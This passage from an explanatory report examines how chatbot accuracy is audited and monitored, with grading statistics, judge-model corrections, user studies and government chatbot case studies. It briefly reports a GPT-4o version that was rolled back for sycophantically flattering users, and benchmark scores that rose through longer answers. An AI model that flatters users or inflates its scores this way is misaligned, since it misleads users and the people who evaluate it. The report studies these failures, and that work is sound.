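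The replies were also 14 months old when the study appeared, because the researchers had collected them in February 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5. LBC's *AI chatbots often ‘hallucinate’ and give inaccurate medical information, study says* reports that the researchers attributed the errors partly to chatbots not accessing real-time data by default. The leading chatbots had web access by August 2025, according to NewsGuard's monitor. The audit is still good evidence about early 2025, including how seldom chatbots declined a loaded medical question. Because peer review takes time, auditors who want to inform current users may have to publish their results before submitting them to a journal.

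NewsGuard's prompts are open to the same objection. NewsGuard responds in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that real users often arrive with an agenda, and that propagandists do use chatbots to produce false stories in bulk. This justifies including such prompts, but not averaging them with neutral ones, because a single rate gives each of the three kinds of prompt a third of the weight whether or not a third of real users behave that way.

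ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an audit of election answers from September, separates ordinary questions about when, where and how to vote from adversarial ones about disputed claims. For each of ten American states, ISD asked 15 ordinary and five adversarial questions in both English and Spanish, which produced 400 replies from each of six current models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The separation lets voters look at the answers to ordinary questions, while regulators worried about manipulation can look at the adversarial set.

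Most audits also lack a baseline. People who don't ask a chatbot will usually search the web, where they can also find falsehoods. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with search engines and found that the chatbots failed less often. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the false story in any way, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The search engines did worse even though one accurate link among several false ones was enough for them to pass.

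### Why the rates differ, and what repetition adds

A single audit can produce very different rates depending on what its authors count as a failure:

| Audit | Wider definition | Narrower definition |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, December 2024 | False answer or non-response: 62% | False answer: 40% |
| BMJ Open audit, February 2025 | Somewhat or highly problematic: 49.6% | Highly problematic: 19.6% |
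| EBU and BBC, published October 2025 | Any significant issue: 45% | Major accuracy issue: 20% |
| Forum AI on elections, published May 2026 | Fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources: 90% | At least one factual error: 36% |

The last row comes from The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI, a startup, used its own AI model to grade ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Yet States United's *AI and Elections*, which also covers early 2026, found no verifiable factual errors in answers to voters' questions from ChatGPT and Google's AI. The results could both be right, because States United tested two products on voting practicalities, while Forum AI covered a wider range of political questions and included Grok, which made factual errors in 52% of its election answers.

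The table doesn't show whether chatbots handle health better than elections, or whether they got worse between 2025 and 2026, because each row has its own questions, chatbots and graders. Even two tests of what looks like the same skill can give conflicting results. GPT-5 did slightly better than its predecessors when Columbia Journalism Review's researchers asked it to identify when, where and by whom photographs were taken. But it was much worse than the older o4-mini-high at working out where a picture was taken in tests by the investigative group Bellingcat.

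Repeating the same audit avoids most of these problems, because the graders and definitions can stay the same while the chatbots change. In its first round, in late 2025, States United found errors in 6.9% of answers from Google's AI and 8.2% of those from ChatGPT. It found none in the second round, though the first round was preliminary, so part of the improvement may come from changes to the test. Counting errors alone would have missed that accurate answers in the second round were often incomplete and did not consistently send voters to the official state source.

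The EBU and BBC report improvements since an earlier BBC study, but warn that results from 22 broadcasters are not directly comparable with results from one.

Auditors who repeat a test also have to decide whether to reuse the questions. NewsGuard picks new claims for every edition, which keeps its monitor current but makes its rates fluctuate. Full Fact's fixed questions allow a cleaner comparison over time, but it has now published them with its model answers, which a chatbot with web search could find. Better scores in the next reports might then show only that the chatbots had retrieved those answers. Full Fact could check for this by keeping some questions private and comparing scores on the public and private sets, as Artificial Analysis does with AA-Omniscience.

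## Continuous evaluation by the operator

Unlike an outside auditor, an operator has a log of every answer and the passages used to produce it, and knows what changed in the system and when. The operator still has to keep evaluating the system, because a test before launch only measures how it performed at the time.

Suppliers keep changing their models. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* web page of safety documents includes an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and a separate addendum for Luna dated 29 October. Other changes come without an announcement. When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, a router chose which model answered each question in ChatGPT. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals such as users switching models.

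Operators also change their own parts of the system. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes an assistant for the British government's website that answers from the site's guidance. Since the first prototype in July 2023, its team has rebuilt the application, adopted Anthropic's models, and added steps that re-rank search results and sort questions by intent. Even small changes can matter. The Icelandic system cited different sources after little more than the format of its references had changed. Documents also go out of date, and users ask questions that nobody thought to test.

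No standard procedure exists for monitoring AI systems in use. The American standards institute NIST (2026) reviewed the literature and held three workshops on the subject, and found repeated calls for more guidance on methods. Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems*, a legal commentary on NIST's report, concludes that validated methods and agreed metrics do not yet exist. An operator therefore has to assemble its own programme from other operators' practices and ordinary statistics.

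### A working programme

The Government Digital Service combines automated tests, expert reading of conversation logs, and live monitoring that flags possible problems for people to review. The student-finance service could begin with a fixed test set containing four kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Example | Reply that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | How many extra semesters can I get for illness? | "Up to two", with the regulation cited |
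| Unanswerable from the corpus | Does an extension affect my health insurance? | An abstention that refers her to the insurer |
| Outdated | When is the application deadline? (last year's page is still in the index) | This year's deadline |
| False premise | How do I claim the refund for semesters lost to illness? (there is none) | A correction of the premise |

Before running the test, staff write down, for each question, the reply that passes and the page that supports it. The test should include several wordings of each question and some conversations with follow-up questions, because both can expose errors that asking each question once would miss. Most questions should be answerable, or a system that declines nearly everything will get a good score.

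The operator reruns the test set after every change to the model, prompt, search tool or documents, and at regular intervals to catch changes that a supplier did not announce. The test should use the settings that users get. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because those settings account for the vast majority of use.

The fixed set can show that a change made the system worse, but not how often real users get wrong answers, so staff grade a random sample of live answers each month. They also grade a sample of abstentions to find questions the service should have answered.

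Error reports from users can't be used to measure how often the system is wrong, because people report only the mistakes they notice. A student who misses a deadline may never trace it to the chatbot's answer. Still, each confirmed report can become a new test question. The Government Digital Service doesn't make one-off fixes for particular queries, because its assistant covers hundreds of thousands of pages and an improvement has to work across all of them. If a report reveals a wrong deadline, staff should look for the underlying fault, such as a search that ranks old pages above new ones, before they consider adding the right date to the prompt.

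Every document in the corpus also needs an owner and a review date. A page about deadlines might need a review each term, and a page about the history of student grants only every few years.

The operator should decide in advance which results will trigger a correction or a rollback, meaning a return to the previous version. Otherwise, a team that has spent months on a new version will be tempted to explain away its bad results. The student-finance service might set these limits:

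| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| A new version fails a question about eligibility or deadlines that the old one passed | Hold the release until staff find the cause |
| The live error rate is significantly above its usual level | Look for the topic responsible, and roll back the latest change if it is the likely cause |
| One confirmed error that could cost a student her benefits | Correct the source or block the topic the same day, and contact affected users where possible |
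| A document passes its review date | Remove it from the index until its owner has checked it |

OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o in spring 2025 because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The company also adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in use, but notes in the *GPT-5 System Card* that changing a prompt has less effect than changing the training. An operator that rents its model can always restore an old prompt or document index, but it can restore an old model only while the supplier still offers it.

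### How many answers to grade

Suppose 5% of the service's answers are usually wrong, and the operator wants to know if the rate rises to 7%. Some samples will contain more errors than others by chance, so a small sample cannot distinguish the two rates. The usual formula for the number of graded answers needed in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test reports a change in only one of 20 comparisons when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real rise of this size four times out of five. With rates of 5% and 7%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1126 / 0.0004, or about 2,200 answers.

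At the Icelandic reviewers' fee of about EUR 10.45 per answer, the costs are:

| Rise in error rate | Graded answers per period | Cost per period |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | about 430 | EUR 4,500 |
| 5% to 7% | about 2,200 | EUR 23,000 |
| 5% to 6% | about 8,200 | EUR 85,000 |

These are minimum numbers, because the formula assumes that errors are independent. In practice, one outdated page can cause dozens of wrong answers in the same week.

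The fixed test set needs fewer questions because both versions of the system answer the same ones. If the new version alone fails 3% of the questions and the old version alone fails another 1%, the error rate has again risen by two points. About 780 questions would be enough to detect that rise with the same power. The operator still needs the larger live sample to find out how the system performs for real users.

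### Correcting a judge model's count

Few public services could spend EUR 23,000 a month on human grading, so operators use judge models to grade most answers. These models make mistakes, which operators have to measure by having people grade some of the same answers.

Two figures describe a judge. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of right answers that it passes. If θ is the true error rate, the judge will flag

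flagged rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term covers the wrong answers it catches, and the second covers the right answers it flags by mistake. Solving for θ gives

θ = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judge models, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) comes with a program that calculates the corrected estimate and a confidence interval.

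Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.96 flags 8% of answers. The estimated error rate is (0.08 + 0.96 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.04/0.76, or 5.3%. In 1,000 answers, about 53 are wrong, and the judge flags 42 of them. It also flags 38 of the 947 right answers. Nearly half of its flags are therefore mistaken, so staff should read a flagged answer before correcting it.

The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the specificity of 0.96 came from 300 right answers, the true value could easily be 0.94 or 0.98. Correcting with those values would give an error rate of 2.7% or 7.7%, a range wider than the rise the operator wants to detect. The correction also magnifies chance variation in the flagged rate. With this judge, detecting a rise from 5% to 7% takes about 5,300 answers per period instead of 2,200, even if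 its sensitivity and specificity are known exactly. Running the judge on 5,300 answers is still much cheaper than having people grade 2,200.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to scientific peer review. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments made similar points. On 164 pairs with known labels, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968, and the researchers used these figures to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. To estimate the uncertainty, they recalculated the result 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random set of papers and varying the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Drawing whole papers allowed for similarities between comments on the same paper, and an operator could draw whole conversations for the same reason.

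Their calculation assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all the pairs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this assumption can reverse the result when an operator compares two models. Suppose the student-finance service switches to a model whose true error rate is 4%, down from 5.3%. The new model phrases its answers differently, and the judge's specificity on them is only 0.93. The judge flags 9.9% of the answers, and the old correction turns this into an estimated error rate of 7.8%, so the operator would roll back the better model. To avoid this, people have to grade some of each new model's answers too.

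The people who check the judge should not see its verdicts. They also need enough wrong answers, and at an error rate of 5%, a random sample of 300 would contain only about 15. Staff can add flagged answers if they then weight the results to match the real proportions. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), the researchers likewise labelled 540 texts without seeing a first judge's scores. They then adjusted the judge's prompt until it matched their labels more closely, and kept another 108 labelled texts to evaluate the final prompt.

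### How accurate judge models are

A judge's accuracy depends mainly on what it has to decide. The easiest task is comparing a reply with a known answer, as in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026). *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) tested a judge on 500 separate facts from short and long replies. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the judge compared answers about statutes with official answers. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) had judges decide whether sources supported the claims in AI search results. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* checked how well its judge recognised abstentions.

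| Study | The judge's task | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Why Don't You Know?* | Match a reply to known answers | 98% to 100% |
| *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* | Grade facts in short and long replies | 92% and 94% |
| *Beyond Case Law* | Grade answers about statutes | 88% |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | Decide whether a source supports a claim | 82% to 95% |
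| *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* | Recognise an abstention | 84% |

People also disagree with each other. The two annotators in the search study agreed on only 88% of the 49 claims they both labelled. Gemini 3 Flash matched the first annotator on 95% of claims and the second on 90%, while GPT-5.2 matched them on 94% and 82%. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the second annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly. Before concluding that the judge is wrong, an operator should check that its own graders share a rule for such cases.

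A judge can also agree with people most of the time and still miss every error. If 5% of answers are wrong, a judge that passes every answer agrees with people 95% of the time. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that two annotators endorsed 99.7% and 99.9% of a judge's verdicts, but treats this as only a limited check because nearly all the labels were the same. Cohen's kappa accounts for such imbalance by measuring agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

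*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers students' questions from policy documents. A GPT-5.4 judge and human raters scored its answers from 0 to 2, and agreement between them, measured by kappa, was low. On groundedness, or whether the documents supported the answer, kappa was 0.40 even though the average scores were almost the same, at 1.67 for the judge and 1.63 for the raters. Similar averages can hide many disagreements about individual answers. On correctness, kappa was only 0.14, and the judge's average score was higher, at 1.44 against 1.24. An operator could perhaps use this judge to track average groundedness, but not to choose which answers to correct.

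The judge in *Beyond Case Law* made the opposite mistake. It marked 37.9% of GPT-4o's answers wrong, compared with 28.0% for the human raters, mostly because it rejected answers that were true but lacked detail. The published counts imply that it flagged 97% of wrong answers (its sensitivity) and accepted 85% of correct ones (its specificity). At those rates, it would flag about 19% of the answers from a system that got only 5% wrong, so an uncorrected count would be nearly four times too high.

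Results from English may not carry over to other languages. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judge models with three experts' grades on 1,994 answers, but acknowledges that its North American graders' judgments may reflect their own culture and language. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, two judge models were stricter than people about fluency, by an amount that varied with the language. The operator of a service in Icelandic or Welsh would have to check its judge model in that language.

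### Developers' measurements of real use

OpenAI published unusually detailed figures when it released GPT-5. It tested four models with web search on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A judge model, also with web access, picked out the factual claims in each reply and looked for errors. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the system card, shows the results:

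| Model | Claims with an error | Replies with a major error | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Both new models were more accurate than the ones they replaced, but they made fewer correct claims per reply (13% fewer for gpt-5-main). Shorter replies have less room for a major error, which may explain a small part of the improvement.

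People agreed with the judge on 75% of the claims they checked. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the judge tended to be right about errors that people had missed. If so, the checked claims must have included an unusually large share that the judge had flagged, because it found errors in at most 13% of any model's claims. The 75% therefore doesn't measure the judge's accuracy on ordinary replies. Nobody can correct the rates in the table without knowing the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The comparison between models is more reliable than the rates, provided the judge treated all four models alike.

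In 2026 OpenAI turned to testing its models on conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer errors than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but cautions that error rates in this test are much higher than in ordinary use. The test measures how well a new model avoids known mistakes. It tends to favour new models because it includes only conversations in which an earlier model failed, and even that model might do better on a second try. The results cannot be combined with the 2025 figures to show a trend.

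OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its replies contained an error only 3% less often. GPT-5.5 made more claims per reply, so each reply had more chances to contain an error. A student who relies on a whole reply would hardly notice the improvement.

OpenAI also tries to predict how a new model will behave by having it respond within past conversations. To check the method for GPT-5.6, OpenAI simulated the older GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's real record. The predicted rates of various kinds of misbehaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a predicted rate of 10 in 100,000 could mean a real rate of about 7 or 15. OpenAI says its judge is less precise for one of these kinds, fabricated facts. The method is too rough for precise forecasts, but a small operator could catch large problems by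 running last month's questions through a new version before release.

A fixed test sometimes predicts live results well. In OpenAI's test of sycophancy, gpt-5-main scored 0.052, 64% lower than GPT-4o's 0.145. In early live trials, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, according to the *GPT-5 System Card*.

xAI has also published a measurement on real questions. *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes a stratified sample of users' information-seeking queries, drawn separately from different groups of queries. The hallucination rate of xAI's fast model with web search fell from 12.09% to 4.22%, according to VentureBeat. xAI averaged the share of claims with errors in each reply, so a reply with one claim counts as much as a reply with twenty. During the first two weeks of November 2025, xAI also gave unannounced early versions of the model to a growing share of users and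 compared their replies with the old model's. Evaluators preferred the new replies 65% of the time, but a preference doesn't establish that a reply is true.

### A government service's results

Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports results from two pilots of the British government's chatbot. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web, and the team graded 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the government's app, and the team reviewed answers to 1,338 questions. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. The service now answers 88% of questions within its scope, partly because it asks users to clarify ambiguous ones.

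If the 90% refers to answers given, the service answers about 79 of every 100 questions within its scope accurately and 9 inaccurately, and leaves 12 unanswered. With the student-finance chatbot's penalty of 9 for each inaccurate answer, it would score about zero. That score is probably too harsh, because assessors pass an answer only if it meets every standard for published content, and many of the failures answered part of the question correctly. The figures don't separate false answers from incomplete ones, which is the distinction a citizen would care about most.

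With 1,338 graded answers in each period, the service could reliably detect a rise in inaccurate answers from 10% to about 13.5%, but would often miss a smaller one. The pilots also took place before the public launch in the app, which Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced on 14 May. Pilot volunteers may ask different questions from people who come across the assistant while trying to renew a passport.

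### Risks in the measurements

A team that sees the same test questions every week will gradually fit the system to them. Scores can also rise without the answers becoming more truthful. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5 scored 63.1, but GPT-5.1's answers were 45% longer, and longer answers have more chances to earn points. After OpenAI adjusted for length, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5 scored 57.7. An operator can guard against both problems by hiding some questions from the developers, as Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private, and by recording answer length alongside the score.

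Reference answers also go out of date. If staff forget to update last year's deadline in the test set, the test will fail a system that gives the right date and pass one that gives the old date. The Open Data Institute plans to refresh its test of questions about gov.uk regularly for this reason. Operators can also link every reference answer to its source page, so that any edit to the page can prompt staff to check the question. When an operator replaces many questions at once, it should run the old and new sets side by side, or it won't know whether a change in the score came from the system or the test.

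A test can stop distinguishing between the best models even when its answers remain correct. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reports that HealthBench, now more than a year old, is approaching a noise ceiling. The best models score so close to the practical maximum that the remaining differences may come from the grading. OpenAI also had to correct Astra's HealthBench scores nineteen days after publishing the card because it had misconfigured the tests. An operator should therefore keep dated versions of its test questions, judge prompt and settings, and check them first when a score jumps.

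The logs create a privacy risk. A student who asks about an extension may describe her illness. Readers of the Government Digital Service's blog post about the pilots wrote about their own benefits and council tax even in public comments, and staff had to edit out personal information. Operators can remove names and dates before anyone grades a conversation, but this can make the grades less accurate. OpenAI suspected that its own process for removing personal details had caused false reports of fabricated facts. Without the date a student fell ill, a grader can't tell whether the chatbot gave her the right deadline. The service could replace the date with the number of days before the deadline, limit who sees the logs, and delete them once the graders have finished.

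Finally, the error rate can fall because the system answers fewer questions. Suppose the student-finance service receives 1,000 questions in each of two months:

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 900 | 700 |
| Wrong | 63 | 35 |
| Right | 837 | 665 |
| Error rate among answers | 7% | 5% |

The service gave 28 fewer wrong answers, but also 172 fewer right ones. Under the scoring rule, this is an improvement only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about six times the reward for a right one. The service's penalty is 9, so its score improved. With a penalty of 3, its score would have fallen even though its error rate improved. The operator should therefore report coverage next to the error rate, and grade enough abstentions to know how many of the 200 additional ones were on questions its documents could have answered.

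## How users take abstentions and what the work demands of organisations

The service in that example declined 200 more questions in its second month. If the students who asked them decide that the chatbot is useless, or switch to one that never declines, fewer people will benefit from the lower error rate. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, describe the same fear that users may stop trusting an AI system that seems less certain, and then stop using it.

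### Experiments on users

Do and Geyer of IBM compared hiding the false parts of an answer with marking them. They asked 148 colleagues in 22 countries to imagine being journalists writing about little-known people. Each participant read four short biographies by ChatGPT, each with a link to its subject's Wikipedia page. On average 43% of the facts in a biography were wrong, and the researchers knew which ones because human annotators had already checked them.

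One group saw the biographies unmarked. For two other groups, the researchers highlighted either the false parts in orange or the true parts in blue. For a fourth group they cut the false parts and left "[..]" in the gaps. For the fifth they made the false parts vague, so that a move "to Paris in 1950" became a move to another country in the 1950s. After each biography, participants judged whether one statement about the person was correct. At the end they rated the system from 1 to 5:

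| Version | Trust in the system | Wish to use it | Statements judged correctly | Opened the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 3.22 | 2.26 | 78% | 58% |
| False parts highlighted | 3.23 | 2.46 | 66% | 37% |
| True parts highlighted | 3.31 | 2.48 | 78% | 60% |
| False parts removed | 3.87 | 2.83 | 86% | 59% |
| False parts made vague | 3.87 | 2.90 | 90% | 56% |

Participants trusted the system significantly more when it hid the false parts, either by removing them or by making them vague. These participants also judged more statements correctly than the group that saw the false parts highlighted. The groups also differed in wanting to use the system and in opening the source, but these differences could be due to chance. Do and Geyer did not ask which version people preferred, and each participant saw only one.

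The result is encouraging for operators who want to withhold doubtful claims, but the experiment made hiding them look easier than it is. The researchers removed exactly the false statements, whereas a live system has to guess which ones are false and will delete some true ones. Participants could also have judged correctly by rejecting any statement they couldn't find in the biography, since only false ones had been removed.

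Readers rated the shortened biographies at 3.07 for completeness and the unmarked ones at 3.45, a difference that was also not significant. Do and Geyer suggest that people who knew nothing about the subject could not tell whether something important was gone. But a student who asks for a deadline would notice at once if the answer left it out. A vague answer such as "in the spring" would not help her, because it may be true but doesn't tell her the date she must apply by. The researchers exclude high-stakes decisions from their conclusions.

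Do and Geyer cite two other experiments on systems that admit doubt. Kim and colleagues (2024) found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and better at judging what was correct. Vössing and colleagues (2022) found that trust fell when a system gave information about its uncertainty and rose when it explained its reasoning. These findings are compatible because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Lower trust is useful if it stops people from acting on wrong answers, but harmful if it also leads them to discard right ones.

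The wording of a refusal also affects how users react. In an experiment by Wester and colleagues (2024), people were less frustrated and more satisfied when a model offered a related topic it could discuss than when it only apologised. One of the styles they compared called the request inappropriate, so the evidence concerns safety refusals as well as abstentions. Even so, the result supports giving the student a partial answer rather than a bare abstention.

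None of this establishes that users stop using a system that abstains. The participants who saw shortened or vague answers were, if anything, more eager to use the system again. But Do and Geyer did not test complete abstention, and a half-hour survey can't measure whether users return a month later. An operator could test this by giving two random groups of users different thresholds for answering and counting how many in each group return.

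Satisfaction surveys are a poor substitute for testing accuracy. In a survey of people who tried the British government's GOV.UK Chat in its app, 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied, according to Government Digital Service. The team analysed 45 responses, so either figure could easily be off by more than ten points. In the first test, nearly 70% found the prototype useful and just under 65% were satisfied (Government Digital Service, 2024). The answers became much more accurate between the two tests, but users were about as satisfied as before. They may not have noticed the errors in the early version, or they may have cared more about other things, such as speed. Satisfaction rose when the team simulated answers that arrived faster than the usual 10.7 seconds.

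### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat is among the best documented public services of this kind. According to *DSIT*, the Government Digital Service's official record of the tool from October 2025, a filter limits the chatbot to roughly 100,000 of the government website's more than 700,000 pages, mainly by excluding types of document likely to contain personal data. Whenever a department publishes or updates a page, the publishing system sends it to the chatbot's index. The prompt instructs the model to ignore what it learned in training.

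If the site doesn't contain a complete answer, the chatbot gives a partial one and points to the closest guidance, or declines. It declines to give advice and rejects any question in which it detects a phone number, email address or card number. A second check by a language model blocks drafts that offer advice or fall short on quality. The government has withheld translation because it can't yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate, according to Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot*.

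Most users liked the prototype, but in January 2024 the Government Digital Service reported that its answers fell short of the accuracy that the site requires and that a few contained hallucinations. The team did not release the chatbot to everyone with the app until 26 March 2026, at first without publicity. By mid-May more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and the team saw the same performance as in the last pilot. The app then had 563,000 registered users, who could choose whether to turn the chatbot on, according to Trendall (2026), in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*.

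Outsiders soon found mistakes. In May, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guides for the public, put common tax questions to the chatbot. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) praises a full and correct answer about tax returns and bank interest. But the chatbot also said that giving a house to a sister would create no capital gains tax, when such a gift generally counts as a sale at market value. Asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension must repay the winter fuel payment, it began with a confident "No", which is correct only if the person's total income is no more than £35,000. The answer mentioned this threshold further down, where a hurried reader might miss it.

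Dan Neidle, the founder of Tax Policy Associates, found a plainer error when he asked whether a £1,000 pay rise from £99,000 would affect his tax-free childcare. The chatbot replied that the scheme had no upper income limit. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* points out that parents lose eligibility at £100,000, a well-known cut-off.

These tests confirm that a corpus of official guidance doesn't prevent false answers, but they can't establish an error rate. LITRG concedes that its sample was much smaller than the government's and covered only tax, and Neidle was looking for faults. In the winter fuel case, the chatbot could have asked about other income before answering, as it already does with some ambiguous questions.

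### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City, by contrast, released its chatbot first, in October 2023, to answer business owners' questions about local rules. When reporters tested it in March 2024, it told them that restaurants could refuse cash and that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, as The Markup (2024) reported. It also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers. The city had required businesses to accept cash since 2020, so a slow update can hardly explain the answer about cash. The chatbot either lacked the right document or failed to use it.

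Mayor Eric Adams admitted that the chatbot's answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept it online, according to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). Within days the city had rewritten the page's warning to call the chatbot a beta product, tell users to double-check its information through the links provided, and warn them not to treat its answers as legal advice. THE CITY (2024) found that the chatbot was still encouraging illegal behaviour. The city later improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions it would accept.

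In March 2025 the city extended the chatbot from business to government services in general. Nine months later, the New York City Comptroller's audit report on the Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity system (2025) described the chatbot as still in beta testing and unable to give consistently accurate answers. The technology office rejected the auditors' findings on project management and contracts and all seven of their recommendations.

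Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams as mayor, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Mamdani acknowledged that the saving of about half a million dollars was trivial beside a $12 billion budget gap. Press reports of wrong answers had brought the chatbot to his staff's attention.

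New York's chatbot failed because it gave wrong answers. This suggests that answering every question is not the safe choice for an operator, though it doesn't prove that users would have accepted more abstentions.

| | GOV.UK Chat | MyCity chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Before general release | Prototype in July 2023, then pilots until 2025 | Public beta from October 2023 |
| When it lacks an answer | Clarifying question, partial answer or abstention | Often a confident wrong answer; later a narrower range of questions |
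| Checks on accuracy | Experts and judge models grade answers | Reporters and city auditors found errors after launch |
| Status | In use since March 2026 | Closed by 4 February 2026 |

### When the user is an official

The British Home Office uses two generative AI tools in asylum decisions. One summarises an applicant's case, and the other searches policy for the caseworker. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July and found errors more often than in the pilot. At that rate, the tool would have to produce over 700,000 summaries before the experts had checked the 2,200 needed to detect a rise in errors from 5% to 7%. According to the group, nobody checks the quality of the policy tool's text.

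Asylum applicants are also in a weaker position than people who use GOV.UK Chat. A caseworker reads the answer, but the applicant suffers if it is wrong. Applicants aren't told that AI summarised their case, and a warning to check the source doesn't help them because they never see the answer. These findings come from a critic and concern summaries as well as answers to questions, but the same problem arises wherever staff use a chatbot to answer someone else's question.

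### The recurring jobs

Someone has to be responsible for maintaining the documents a system answers from. GOV.UK Chat has an advantage because departments already maintain the pages for human readers, and its index updates automatically. The Icelandic archive, which nobody had updated since 2013, had no such arrangement. Automatic updates keep the corpus as current as the website, but they don't show whether a page is clear. If guidance puts an exception three paragraphs below a rule, a patient reader may find it, but a system that retrieves one section at a time may retrieve the rule without the exception. The person responsible for a page therefore needs to hear about wrong answers that came from it.

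Grading takes subject knowledge as well as time. The Government Digital Service drew on content designers and specialists from other departments. Anyone can check whether an answer about capital gains tax matches the retrieved page, but it takes a tax specialist to notice that the answer omits the rule on gifts.

Somebody must also decide how many errors are acceptable. When Government Digital Service announced the release of GOV.UK Chat, it gave several reasons for it: the chatbot saved people time, its accuracy of 90% was in line with industry benchmarks, and it scored higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. It did not name any error limit set beforehand. Comparison with other chatbots is a weak argument, since someone without GOV.UK Chat might read the guidance or phone a helpline instead. The responsible minister, Ian Murray, claimed that the chatbot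 was "much more accurate than the human context", according to LBC. Grading a sample of helpline calls by the same rules would test that claim.

The work of investigating inaccurate answers depends on the number of questions as much as on the error rate. If all 15,000 questions in the first seven weeks were within scope, an answer rate of 88% and an accuracy of 90% would mean about 1,300 inaccurate answers. Many were probably incomplete rather than false, but each needs someone who can find the cause.

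Corrections are harder when a service protects privacy well. Which? reports that GOV.UK Chat keeps its logs for 12 months but stores them separately from users' login identities. The team could therefore find every copy of the wrong childcare answer without knowing whom to contact. Users can see their own history for 90 days, so the app could attach a correction there without revealing anyone's identity to staff.

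The question of who is responsible for harm remains. The official record names the Director of Products and Services as GOV.UK Chat's senior responsible owner. It offers no appeals process, on the grounds that the tool makes no decisions. Government Digital Service relies on users to check the linked pages. LITRG reminds taxpayers that they remain responsible for following the rules, and advises them to keep screenshots of the chatbot's answers. New York likewise made visitors accept its chatbot's limitations before using it.

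The experiment at IBM suggests that such warnings offer limited protection. Participants could open the source with one click and had been told to imagine that mistakes would damage their reputations, but even the group that opened it most often did so only 60% of the time. Linking to sources is still worthwhile because it lets careful users and auditors find errors, but it doesn't justify a higher error rate, since many people will act on the answer without clicking.

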